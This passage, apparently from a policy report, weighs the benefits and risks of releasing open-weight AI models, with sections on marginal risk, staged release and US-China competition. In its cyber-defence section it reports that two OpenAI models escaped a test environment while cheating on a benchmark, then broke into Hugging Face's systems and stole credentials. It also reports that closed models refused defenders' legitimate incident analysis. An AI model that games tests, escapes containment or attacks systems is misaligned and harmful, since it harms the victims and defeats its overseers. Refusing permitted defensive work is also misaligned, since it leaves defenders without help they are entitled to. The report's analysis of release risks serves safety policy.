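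#### Do the savings depend on frontier releases?

Most of the savings come from models well below the frontier. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads where the size is known, and those with over 100 billion account for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. Mozilla found in September that the best open model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best one for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. That gap is large for difficult research but may not matter for simple tasks such as sorting invoices.

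A frontier release could also force down the price of the best closed models. Investors seem to have expected K3 to have only a modest effect. Around its launch, shares in Z.ai's parent fell 35% and shares in MiniMax fell 17%, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Other news affected the markets that week, so Taboga does not use these falls to measure K3's effect. They are consistent with K3 mainly threatening companies that sell little besides a model, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell the software, support and guarantees around theirs.

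Today's prices may not last, because somebody also has to pay for training. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, warns that if open developers rely on distillation, they are "largely hitchhiking" on the closed companies' spending. DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, according to Mozilla. But its permissive licence lets other hosts offer the same model for less, an option that customers of a closed model can't count on.

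### Privacy and control

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records, source code or legal files to anyone. It can also fine-tune the model on those files and keep the resulting weights. The developer of a closed model can promise not to store a customer's data, but the customer has to trust that promise.

Many organisations prefer a supplier's contractual promise to hosting a model themselves. A hospital can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but, as Taboga notes, it has nobody to hold responsible for a downloaded model. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common difficulties were hardware costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance concerns (26%) and maintenance (24%). So security concerns deter some people from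 self-hosting, even though it is meant to ease those concerns.

A model that runs on the user's own device also works without a connection. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which can't wait a few tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant server. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a phone model that works without a signal. These uses need small models, and a drone couldn't carry the hardware to run K3.

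Releasing the weights of a frontier model would help an organisation whose work is both secret and very difficult, such as a bank searching its own software for subtle flaws. Waiting six months for an equally capable open model would delay that work by six months. The wait would matter very little for routine jobs, because a model that can already summarise medical records will still be able to do so six months later.

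### A supply that no provider can withdraw

Forlini reports that the Trump administration effectively forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026. A business that had built its product on Fable could only switch models or wait. Closed developers also retire old models and change existing ones, sometimes in ways that break customers' software.

Moonshot's own service had the same weakness. Within days of launching K3, the company had more customers than it could serve and paused new subscriptions. Nobody else could offer the model yet. A week later the weights were public, and customers could go to another host.

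The guarantee covers only the copy a customer already has, and only while the customer can find machines to run it on. A government that wanted to stop people from using K3 could pressure the cloud companies, on which most users would still depend. The guarantee is strongest for a smaller model that an organisation can run on hardware it owns.

A weaker model can also serve as a backup. A hospital that lost access to Fable could keep working with an open model six months behind, though it might get worse answers. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American companies release open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. That would provide dependable backups without requiring companies to release each new model immediately. The leading companies currently keep even their older models closed,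 partly because they fear distillation.

### Independent safety research

Some experiments are impossible through an ordinary API. Researchers need the weights, or something close to them, to read a model's internal activity or find out how much fine-tuning it takes to remove its refusals. Artzi, who works at Google DeepMind but was writing as a Cornell professor, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research".

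Published weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way, and anyone who doubts the results can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

General research on how language models work seldom needs the strongest ones. Lambert's list of open-weight models that have been important for research includes Meta's OPT and Llama and several versions of Qwen, but not Kimi or GLM. O'Brien and colleagues studied filtering dangerous knowledge using models with only 6.9 billion weights. For questions about training data, a small model that comes with its data, such as OLMo, is more useful than K3 without its data.

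But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, and testing an older model can't show whether a newer one has a particular flaw. Supervised access could fill much of this gap. A developer would let approved researchers run experiments on its own servers, including fine-tuning and reading internal activity, without letting them copy the weights. Theft and misuse would be less likely than if the weights were published, but the developer could turn away its critics or delay embarrassing results. Supervised access is a good substitute only if someone other than the developer decides who gets access and the researchers can publish what they find.

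### Tools for cyber defenders

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

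The attackers were two closed OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Other closed models, which Brookings identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, refused to help with much of the investigation into the breach.

This is strong evidence that defenders benefit from having an open model ready, but weaker evidence for publishing the strongest models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being about four months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

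Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, found something similar for another defensive job. They gave 26 models 50 tasks, each of which involved reading a report about an attack, searching computer logs for traces of it and writing a rule to detect it in future. When the models had enough turns to finish, GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 out of 1 at a total cost of $2, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at a cost of $50. Qwen3.8-27B, which has only 27 billion weights, matched GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.68. The differences at the top are too small to rank the models, and the test did not include Fable or Mythos. Still, much defensive work evidently doesn't need the largest open models.

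Finding unknown flaws before attackers do is harder, and a cheap model can be expensive to use if it raises many false alarms. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends comparing the cost of the whole process for results of the same quality. Suppose an engineer's time to check each suspected flaw costs $100. If a model costs $10 per suspected flaw and is right half the time, the total cost is $220 per real flaw. If a model costs $1 per suspected flaw and is right one time in ten, the total is $1,010.

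The letter's signers argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Publishing the weights would give defenders such a model, but attackers would get it on the same day. Amodei doubts that defenders would end up with the advantage, especially in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus while a defence takes years to build.

Supervised access can give defenders the stronger model first. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offers verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with safeguards that allow work such as malware analysis and sorting reported vulnerabilities. Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals by enrolling in advance, but its staff would have had to send the log, including the stolen credentials, to an outside company, OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack.

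Such programmes also let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes. A large bank will probably qualify more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. Supervised access works best for defenders who can prepare, and an open model a few months behind the frontier is a useful fallback for everyone else.

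### Power in a few hands

If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, whoever controls the best models could decide which businesses, researchers and governments may use them. Brookings warns that a few companies with closed models could also shape regulation to keep competitors out. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, accuses Anthropic of doing this with its campaign against distillation, arguing that a ban on the Chinese developers it accused would give the company "substantial economic security". Amodei denies seeking a ban.

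Governments could also abuse this control. A government that wants to restrict a closed model has to pressure only one company, as the Fable case showed. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* discusses this concern in light of Anthropic's legal dispute with the US Department of War. Publishing the weights makes such control much harder, because thousands of people may have copies.

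Open weights weaken model developers' control over everyone else, but they may strengthen other powerful institutions. Taboga argues that open weights move profits around the industry without eliminating them. If models are free, the companies that have the chips, data centres and customers gain influence, and several of those companies signed the letter. A government with many chips can also do more with a published model than a citizens' group can, including surveillance.

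The supply of strong open models is itself concentrated. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. Some supporters of open weights also want American open models to increase national influence, which is a different aim from spreading power.

Releasing a small or older model does less to prevent concentration of power than it does to provide the other benefits. If a few companies kept systems that could automate research or break into most networks, giving everyone else last year's model wouldn't remove their advantage. The argument for releasing frontier models is therefore strongest if AI is about to become extraordinarily powerful. But such models would also be the most dangerous to release, and a company could still keep its best system private while publishing the next best. Antitrust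 law, outside inspection and limits on government use of AI could reduce some of the concentration without the release of any weights, though all depend on governments that may want the power for themselves.

### Is it like open-source software?

The signers begin their letter with the success of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. The comparison with open-weight models works fairly well for economics. In the 1990s, software companies feared that free alternatives would destroy their profits. But many customers still wanted to pay for a finished product with support, demand grew for everyone, and companies such as Microsoft eventually built businesses on the free software. Taboga sees similar signs in AI, where use of open and closed models has grown together and OpenAI has published open-weight models of its own.

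Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run. They suggest that open-weight AI may have similar benefits, but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. The estimate is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit from open-weight AI would come from frontier models.

The comparison with open-source software fails on security. In April 2014, the maintainers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, announced a flaw called Heartbleed that let strangers read private data from servers. They released a corrected version the same day, and website owners had good reason to install it. A model's weights cannot be withdrawn once they are published, and people who want to misuse them have no reason to switch to a safer version.

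Outsiders also contribute to open-weight models and free software in different ways. A volunteer can improve Linux with a laptop and spare time, and the maintainers can add the change to the version everyone uses. People who fine-tune K3 usually produce separate models, and building its successor takes thousands of processors. As Artzi points out, free software depends mainly on donated labour, while training a model also requires a lot of hardware and electricity.

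Open-weight models therefore depend on companies that can change their minds. Meta, for example, switched to closed models after Llama, then published Muse Spark Open in October 2026.

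## How can one judge whether a particular release adds risk?

A fair judgement of a release counts only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. To estimate this, an assessor compares what would happen if the developer published the model with what would happen if it didn't. The hardest part is often predicting what other developers will do.

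### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted a procedure from computer security in which an assessor goes through six steps for one kind of misuse at a time. Their first example was hackers automating the search for software flaws.

1. **Name the threat.** The assessor states who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
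2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had tools for this job, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build several layers of security so that one flaw isn't enough.
4. **Look for evidence that open models add risk.** In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to automate the search.
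5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models can improve defenders' tools too, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed before open image models, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But open models let people train a version on one victim and share it with others who have no technical skill, and there were already real victims. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was no longer feasible. Removing the specially trained versions and the images was more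 practical.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that those six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

The procedure holds up better today than its conclusion about hacking. Attackers have since used DeepSeek V4-Pro in real campaigns, and GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without help, so anyone applying step 4 now would find evidence that was missing in 2024. The assumption in step 6 also fails if a developer releases the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones, because attackers would get it on the same day as most defenders.

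An assessor also has to choose a baseline to compare the release against. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, including the internet without language models and a closed release of the same model. GLM-5.3 adds a lot to what a hacker can do with a search engine, but less to what they could do with a jailbroken closed model. People who disagree about whether a release is dangerous may be using different baselines.

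People may disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated, and warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe. Someone who demands proof of added risk before holding a model back will often reach the opposite decision from the same facts. Because nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, it is reasonable to put more of the burden of proof on the developer, at least when the model is stronger than anything already available.

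### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. Other developers had mostly reported only how often their models refused harmful requests.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still answered general science questions about as well as before.

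For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI blocked websites that contained the solutions.

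They then compared the retrained model with o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | One point better on a test of tacit knowledge, worse on OpenAI's other tests, and about equal on average on tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Generally the best, but often by little. On SecureBio's tests, 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
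| **Hacking** | No better on any test | Not compared |

The hacking results were poor in absolute terms. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks. Training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles made little difference, because it mostly failed by managing time badly, using tools clumsily or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network.

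In biology, the comparison with o3 helps in judging absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its High threshold, so a model no better than o3 was probably below it too. But the release could still have added risk, because OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public didn't have. The comparison with downloadable models is a better guide to marginal risk, and the researchers concluded from it that gpt-oss might add a little in biology without substantially advancing what was available.

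Epoch AI's index of general ability supports that conclusion, since it ranks an open-weight Qwen model from the month before above gpt-oss.

Because the researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, the test made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, which exaggerated the marginal risk. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had removed before training. A determined attacker might therefore have got more out of gpt-oss than they did, which would mean the test understated both kinds of risk.

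OpenAI also ran the test on a model it wanted to publish, gpt-oss. Still, the test measured what an attacker would have after the release. The result is weak evidence about today's models, which are much better at the long tasks that gpt-oss could not finish.

### Meta's two decisions on Muse Spark

Meta released the first version of Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta's testers could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. They rated the risks from hacking and loss of control "moderate or lower".

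Meta then added trained refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. It judged that these safeguards reduced the risk in chemistry and biology to "moderate or lower" as well. But the testers assumed users would not have the weights, so they did not test malicious fine-tuning. Meta's verdict therefore covered only Muse Spark as used through its own products.

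Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, especially in biology. Meta kept the model closed because it could not safely contain these risks in an open release, according to Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*.

The April report also contains a comparison with three unnamed open models. It covers tasks that Meta considered bottlenecks for someone planning an attack:

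| Test (scores in %) | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

On these figures, an open release would have added some risk in chemistry but perhaps very little in biology, the area Wang emphasised. That would make Meta's decision easier to defend on absolute risk than on marginal risk. But Meta tested Muse Spark with its trained refusals in place, so a copy retrained to remove them could have scored higher.

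Meta widened access in stages. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* reassessed the next version because people would be able to do more with it, including through an API. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that on 10 August Meta published a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Meta published those weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, more than nine weeks later.

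The open model, which PyTorch identifies as version 1.2, was not the one Meta had held back in April. Meta had also replaced or renamed its safety rules. In April it applied its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and in October it announced that the open model met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

The announcement doesn't explain what had happened to the biological risk. Version 1.2 may have been less useful for making weapons, or further tests may have been reassuring. Meta may also have changed its thresholds, or thought the release mattered less because Z.ai and Moonshot had published strong models over the summer. The extra safety training Meta gave the open model would not be enough by itself, since users can undo it.

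Meta published detailed results in a model card alongside the weights, but had not yet published the full evaluation report. In April, it had promised that such reports would explain its deployment decisions. A late report matters less for a closed model, because the developer can restrict the model if outsiders find a mistake. Outsiders should be able to check the reasoning behind an open-weight release before the developer publishes the weights.

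Meta's broader argument had changed too. Zuckerberg's August essay *The Future is for Everyone* described a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. On this view, keeping a model closed has its own dangers, which should be weighed against those of releasing it. But Meta does not apply the argument to every model. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) notes that the company keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

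### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers can defend almost any release by arguing that somebody else will soon offer an equally capable model. The argument is sometimes right, but its strength depends on how soon the other model will arrive and how certain its arrival is.

As an illustration, suppose that a release causes 2 units of harm a month until an equally capable open-weight model appears elsewhere. After that, the harm would have happened even without the release. If an equal model is certain to appear in 3 months, the release adds 6 units of harm.

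Now suppose that an equal model is only 60% likely to appear in 3 months, and otherwise won't appear within the 24 months that the assessor is considering. The expected number of months is

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 24 = 11.4

and the release adds 22.8 units. The most likely outcome is still a wait of 3 months, but the expected harm is almost four times as high as if that wait were certain.

| Chance of an equal model in 3 months | Expected months of added harm | Units of harm |
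|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 6 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 60% | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| 0% | 24 | 48 |

Even a developer that is 90% sure should expect 70% more harm than one that is certain.

The release also brings benefits. If they are worth 3 units a month, the release has a net gain of 1 unit a month. The total gain is 3 units if a rival is certain to publish in 3 months, and 11.4 units in the 60% case. If the benefits are worth only 1 unit a month, the release loses the same amounts. An early rival release shortens the harm and the benefit equally, so it makes the decision matter less but doesn't turn a harmful release into a good one.

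The argument therefore works only if releasing first has some benefit that doesn't shrink as the wait for a rival's release gets shorter. For example, the developer may gain customers or prestige. If that gain is worth 5 units to the company, and each month of earlier release brings others 1 unit of benefit and 2 of harm, then releasing 3 months before a rival would produce a net gain of 2 units, but only because the company's gain of 5 outweighs everyone else's loss of 3.

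An "equal" model must also be as dangerous and as free of safeguards as the one being released. A closed model with the same score doesn't count, because its developer can block hackers and ban their accounts. An open-weight model with the same general score may still be less dangerous, either because it is much weaker at hacking or because its developer kept dangerous biology out of its training data.

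Unless Amazon's Ergo has some unusual dangerous skill, its release gave criminals little, because anyone could already download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same argument would be much weaker for releasing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model at the time. Past lags suggest that an open-weight model might match it within about half a year, but nobody could be certain, and until one did, the release would enable harm and benefit that no existing open model could provide.

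The argument that a rival will publish anyway can also be circular. Developer A may publish because it expects B to, and B because it expects A to. Each may predict the other correctly, even though both models would have stayed closed if either company had expected the other to wait. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. An assessor should therefore ask whether the rival is able to publish and has its own reasons to, not just whether it might respond.

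### What marginal risk can miss

Comparing each release only with existing models can hide growing risk, because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 100 points on some scale, and the best open-weight model has 70. If each new release adds 4 points, every developer can truthfully report a small change from the previous model, but the eighth release reaches 102. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in their own report on gpt-oss and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

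An absolute limit would stop the series before 100 if every developer followed it. Once one developer has published a model above the limit, withholding comparable models does less good. The limit therefore matters most for a developer about to release a model more capable than any that people can already download.

A similar problem arises when two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day. Each can say that its own release added no risk because the other model would have caused the same harm, even though the two releases together caused all of it. An assessor can avoid this mistake by estimating the combined effect of both releases before dividing responsibility between the companies.

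**A release can speed up the next one.** Other developers can study a published model, build on its design or train their own models on its answers. Suppose the release in the earlier example brings the next, more dangerous model forward by one month, and that extra month causes 5 units of harm. With monthly benefits of 3 units and monthly harm of 2, the release would lose 2 units overall, instead of gaining 3, if a rival were certain to publish in 3 months. In the 60% case, it would still gain 6.4 units. So a release shortly before a rival's can be worse than one that gives people something they would otherwise have lacked for years.

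A release's effect on other developers' progress is hard to measure because developers rarely know exactly which ideas or data made the difference. The effect should be largest for a model at the frontier, especially if its developer also explains how it trained the model. The effect could also be beneficial if the release speeds up work on defences more than work on attacks.

Counting past harm can miss the risk of rare catastrophes. An average of 2 units of harm a month could consist of 1 unit from ordinary crime and 1 unit from a 1 in 10,000 monthly chance of a catastrophe causing 10,000 units. There would be a 99.8% chance of two years passing without the catastrophe, and someone counting actual harm over that time would see about 1 unit a month and conclude that the estimate had been double the true figure.

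Ten such models with independent risks would have about a 2.4% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in two years. A society might reasonably refuse that risk even if the benefits were larger on average, since it can recover from many small losses but perhaps not from one enormous one. An assessment should therefore report the chance of catastrophe separately from the expected harm. OpenAI took a step toward this when it tested what a well-funded attacker could do with gpt-oss, because the average user would never try to build a weapon.

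The six-step procedure doesn't solve these problems, and Kapoor and colleagues did not present it as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, consider the downsides of not publishing, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take control. Despite these limits, estimating marginal risk is better than attributing every harmful use of a model to its release, or dismissing all the risk because some information was already online.

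### Preparation time

The timing of a release can matter as much as whether it happens, because it affects how long defenders have to prepare. During this preparation time, they can use a capability and respond to it before it becomes available without safeguards.

Defenders who had access to Mythos Preview from the start had nearly five months to prepare before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar exploit-building skills. Others had less time, because defenders can start preparing only when they can use the model or receive fixes from someone who can.

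Whether a five-month gap between the launch of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open-weight model gives defenders enough time depends on how long their work takes and when they can start. Suppose they need one month to find the serious flaws in some software, one month to fix them, and three months to get most users to install the fixes. If they get access to the closed model a month after its launch, they have only four months before the open release, and users would be exposed for the last month of the work. Earlier access or a slightly later open release could prevent this.

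Delaying a release helps less if defenders don't use the extra months to write fixes and install them. A hospital that installs updates once a year may be just as vulnerable after a delay, and some industrial machines never get updates. Fixes can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and exploit it where the fix hasn't been installed.

Preparation takes much longer in biology, where defenders may need new vaccines, stocks of protective equipment or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Delaying a release by a few months would let them start some of this work, but no realistic delay would let them finish. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have to keep the weights private or remove the dangerous ability in a way that survives retraining.

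### Delaying and staging a release

A frontier developer that wants to publish its weights could first give defenders supervised access and wait while they fix the flaws they find. Another illustrative calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose an open release would cause 4 units of harm a month for the first three months, while many flaws remain unfixed, and 1 unit a month afterwards. Suppose also that the benefits that depend on having the weights are worth 3 units a month.

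Waiting three months avoids 12 units of harm and gives up 9 units of benefit, a gain of 3. Waiting another three months avoids only 3 more units of harm and gives up 9 more units of benefit, a loss of 6. The developer should wait three months and then publish. If another company publishes an equal model after one month, the delay gains only 1 unit, because from then on the harm and benefit will happen whether or not the developer waits.

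The calculation counts only the benefits that require the weights, because customers can still use the model through the developer's service during the three-month delay. They lose only privacy and control in that time, so a short delay does less harm than it first appears.

Staged release is a procedure for doing this gradually. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which the degree of openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety, so that some models would go further than others. For a frontier model with strong hacking skills, the stages might be:

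| Who can use the model | What the developer learns | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff and outside testers | What the model can do after malicious fine-tuning | The worst case is below a fixed limit |
| Approved defenders | Which flaws it finds and how quickly people fix them | Users have installed fixes for the most serious flaws |
| The public, through a monitored service | What ordinary users and criminals try to do with it | The developer has dealt with any unexpected misuse |
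| Anyone, with the weights | How people use and change the model, but too late to withdraw it | No further stage |

A model that fails the first condition could still go to approved defenders or, with enough safeguards, to the public as a service, but it would not reach the last stage. Conditions are better than a fixed date because they depend on whether the defenders' work is finished. But a delay also needs regular review, or a developer could use unfinished repairs as an excuse to keep a profitable model closed forever.

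OpenAI tried a simple form of staged release with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November and watching for misuse in between. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, three months before OpenAI did. This ended the waiting period earlier than OpenAI had planned, though GPT-2 turned out to be far less dangerous than some people had feared.

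Recent waiting periods have been short, at eleven days for Kimi K3 and two weeks for GLM-5.3. That may be enough to find some urgent flaws, but not for most organisations to install the fixes.

Monitoring during the early stages can also miss future attackers, because a criminal who knows that the weights will be public in three months has good reason to behave well until then. Few signs of misuse on the service would therefore be weak evidence that the open release will be safe. The malicious fine-tuning test is more informative here because it doesn't depend on attackers revealing their plans.

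Delaying a release helps most when the model is clearly ahead of every downloadable one. For a model like Ergo, a long delay would deprive users of the weights without giving defenders much extra time, since attackers already have a better model. A developer that is far ahead can give defenders several months on its own, but it can't guarantee that time once other developers are close behind.

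## Does competition between countries favour openness, secrecy or slowing down?

A developer that delays a release to give defenders time has to hope that no rival publishes first. Governments face a similar problem, because the best American models are only a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones. People use this short lead to argue for three policies: publishing strong American models, keeping them secret, and slowing down together with China. Each argument also relies on assumptions about influence, power or trust, and there is little evidence for some of these.

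### Three arguments from the same lead

Supporters of publishing point out that Chinese developers will soon offer something nearly as good anyway. Thompson (2026), in *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expects that "the frontier labs will be fine" and wants the United States to make open alternatives to Chinese models possible. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise calls for "leading open models founded on American values". Written out, the argument is roughly this:

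1. People around the world will build on the best open-weight models they can get.
2. A country gains lasting influence when others build on its models.
3. Because the American lead is short, keeping weights private denies other countries very little.
4. Publishing would do more for American influence than for Chinese developers trying to catch up.

Others see a short lead as something to protect. Anthropic's chief executive writes in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". President Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The argument for secrecy needs these premises:

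1. The country with the most capable AI can gain great military or economic power over the rest.
2. A Chinese lead would be much more dangerous than an American one.
3. Because the lead is short, Americans can't afford to give any of it away.
4. Secrecy, better security and export controls can preserve it.

The third group thinks a few months is too little time to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, wants to "pause AI R&D as soon as possible" and then negotiate with China. That argument assumes:

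1. Nobody yet knows how to make AI far more capable than people safe.
2. Finding out will take longer than the American lead.
3. If the United States slowed down alone for that long, China would overtake it and run the same risks.
4. China would accept a joint slowdown, and each country could check that the other was complying.

Many people combine these views. The Trump administration wants to win the race and have American companies publish weights. Amodei wants to protect the lead and use part of it to work on safety. If negotiations failed, Lifland would favour resuming AI development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

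### Do downloads bring lasting influence?

Chinese open-weight models are popular, as their shares of downloads and OpenRouter traffic show. But the argument for publishing holds only if this popularity lasts, and Meta's experience suggests it may not. Llama once led too, but Chinese models displaced it within about a year. A company that switched from Llama to Qwen can switch again, since hosts often sell many models through the same interface.

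Publishing weights also gives up the most direct form of control, the ability to cut people off. Google's Android shows how much this matters. The core of Android is open source, but Google's power over phone makers has come mainly from its app store and services, which it licenses separately and which most phones outside China rely on. When the United States restricted Huawei in 2019, Huawei could keep using the open code but lost Google's apps on new phones, and its sales abroad collapsed.

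A published model could still bring influence through the hardware and tools used to run it. A ministry that buys Huawei processors to run DeepSeek may keep them for five years, even if it changes models every few months. Local engineers learn the supplier's tools, and later purchases tend to fit the existing equipment. Political opinions trained into the model might also affect what people read, though a government that dislikes them can fine-tune the model or choose another.

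Wu (2026) argues in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* that China is using "cheap-enough, good-enough" models to reduce the profits on premium AI. If that works, American companies would have less money for research. This effect would last only as long as somebody in China kept paying to train new models and give them away.

On balance, influence is a decent reason for American companies to publish some good models, but not their best ones. People choosing an open-weight model compare it with others they can download, so an American model has to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro to win them over but doesn't have to match Claude Fable 5.2. Publishing Fable's weights would win more users for a while, but it would also give Chinese developers the strongest public model to study and build on.

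### How a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) uses game theory to model how much care teams would take in a race to build a powerful AI. Each of *n* teams is randomly given a capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely, and if the AI does not, the result is a disaster for everyone.

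A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es*, so the gain is *des*/μ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, or *d*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the two are equal, which gives

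s = μ / (ne)

with a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That would give it a success worth just under *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* for letting the leader win. The leader can keep the runner-up from trying as long as

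s ≤ Δ / e

so it chooses exactly that much safety and no more. The table shows the average chance of disaster that these formulas give when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

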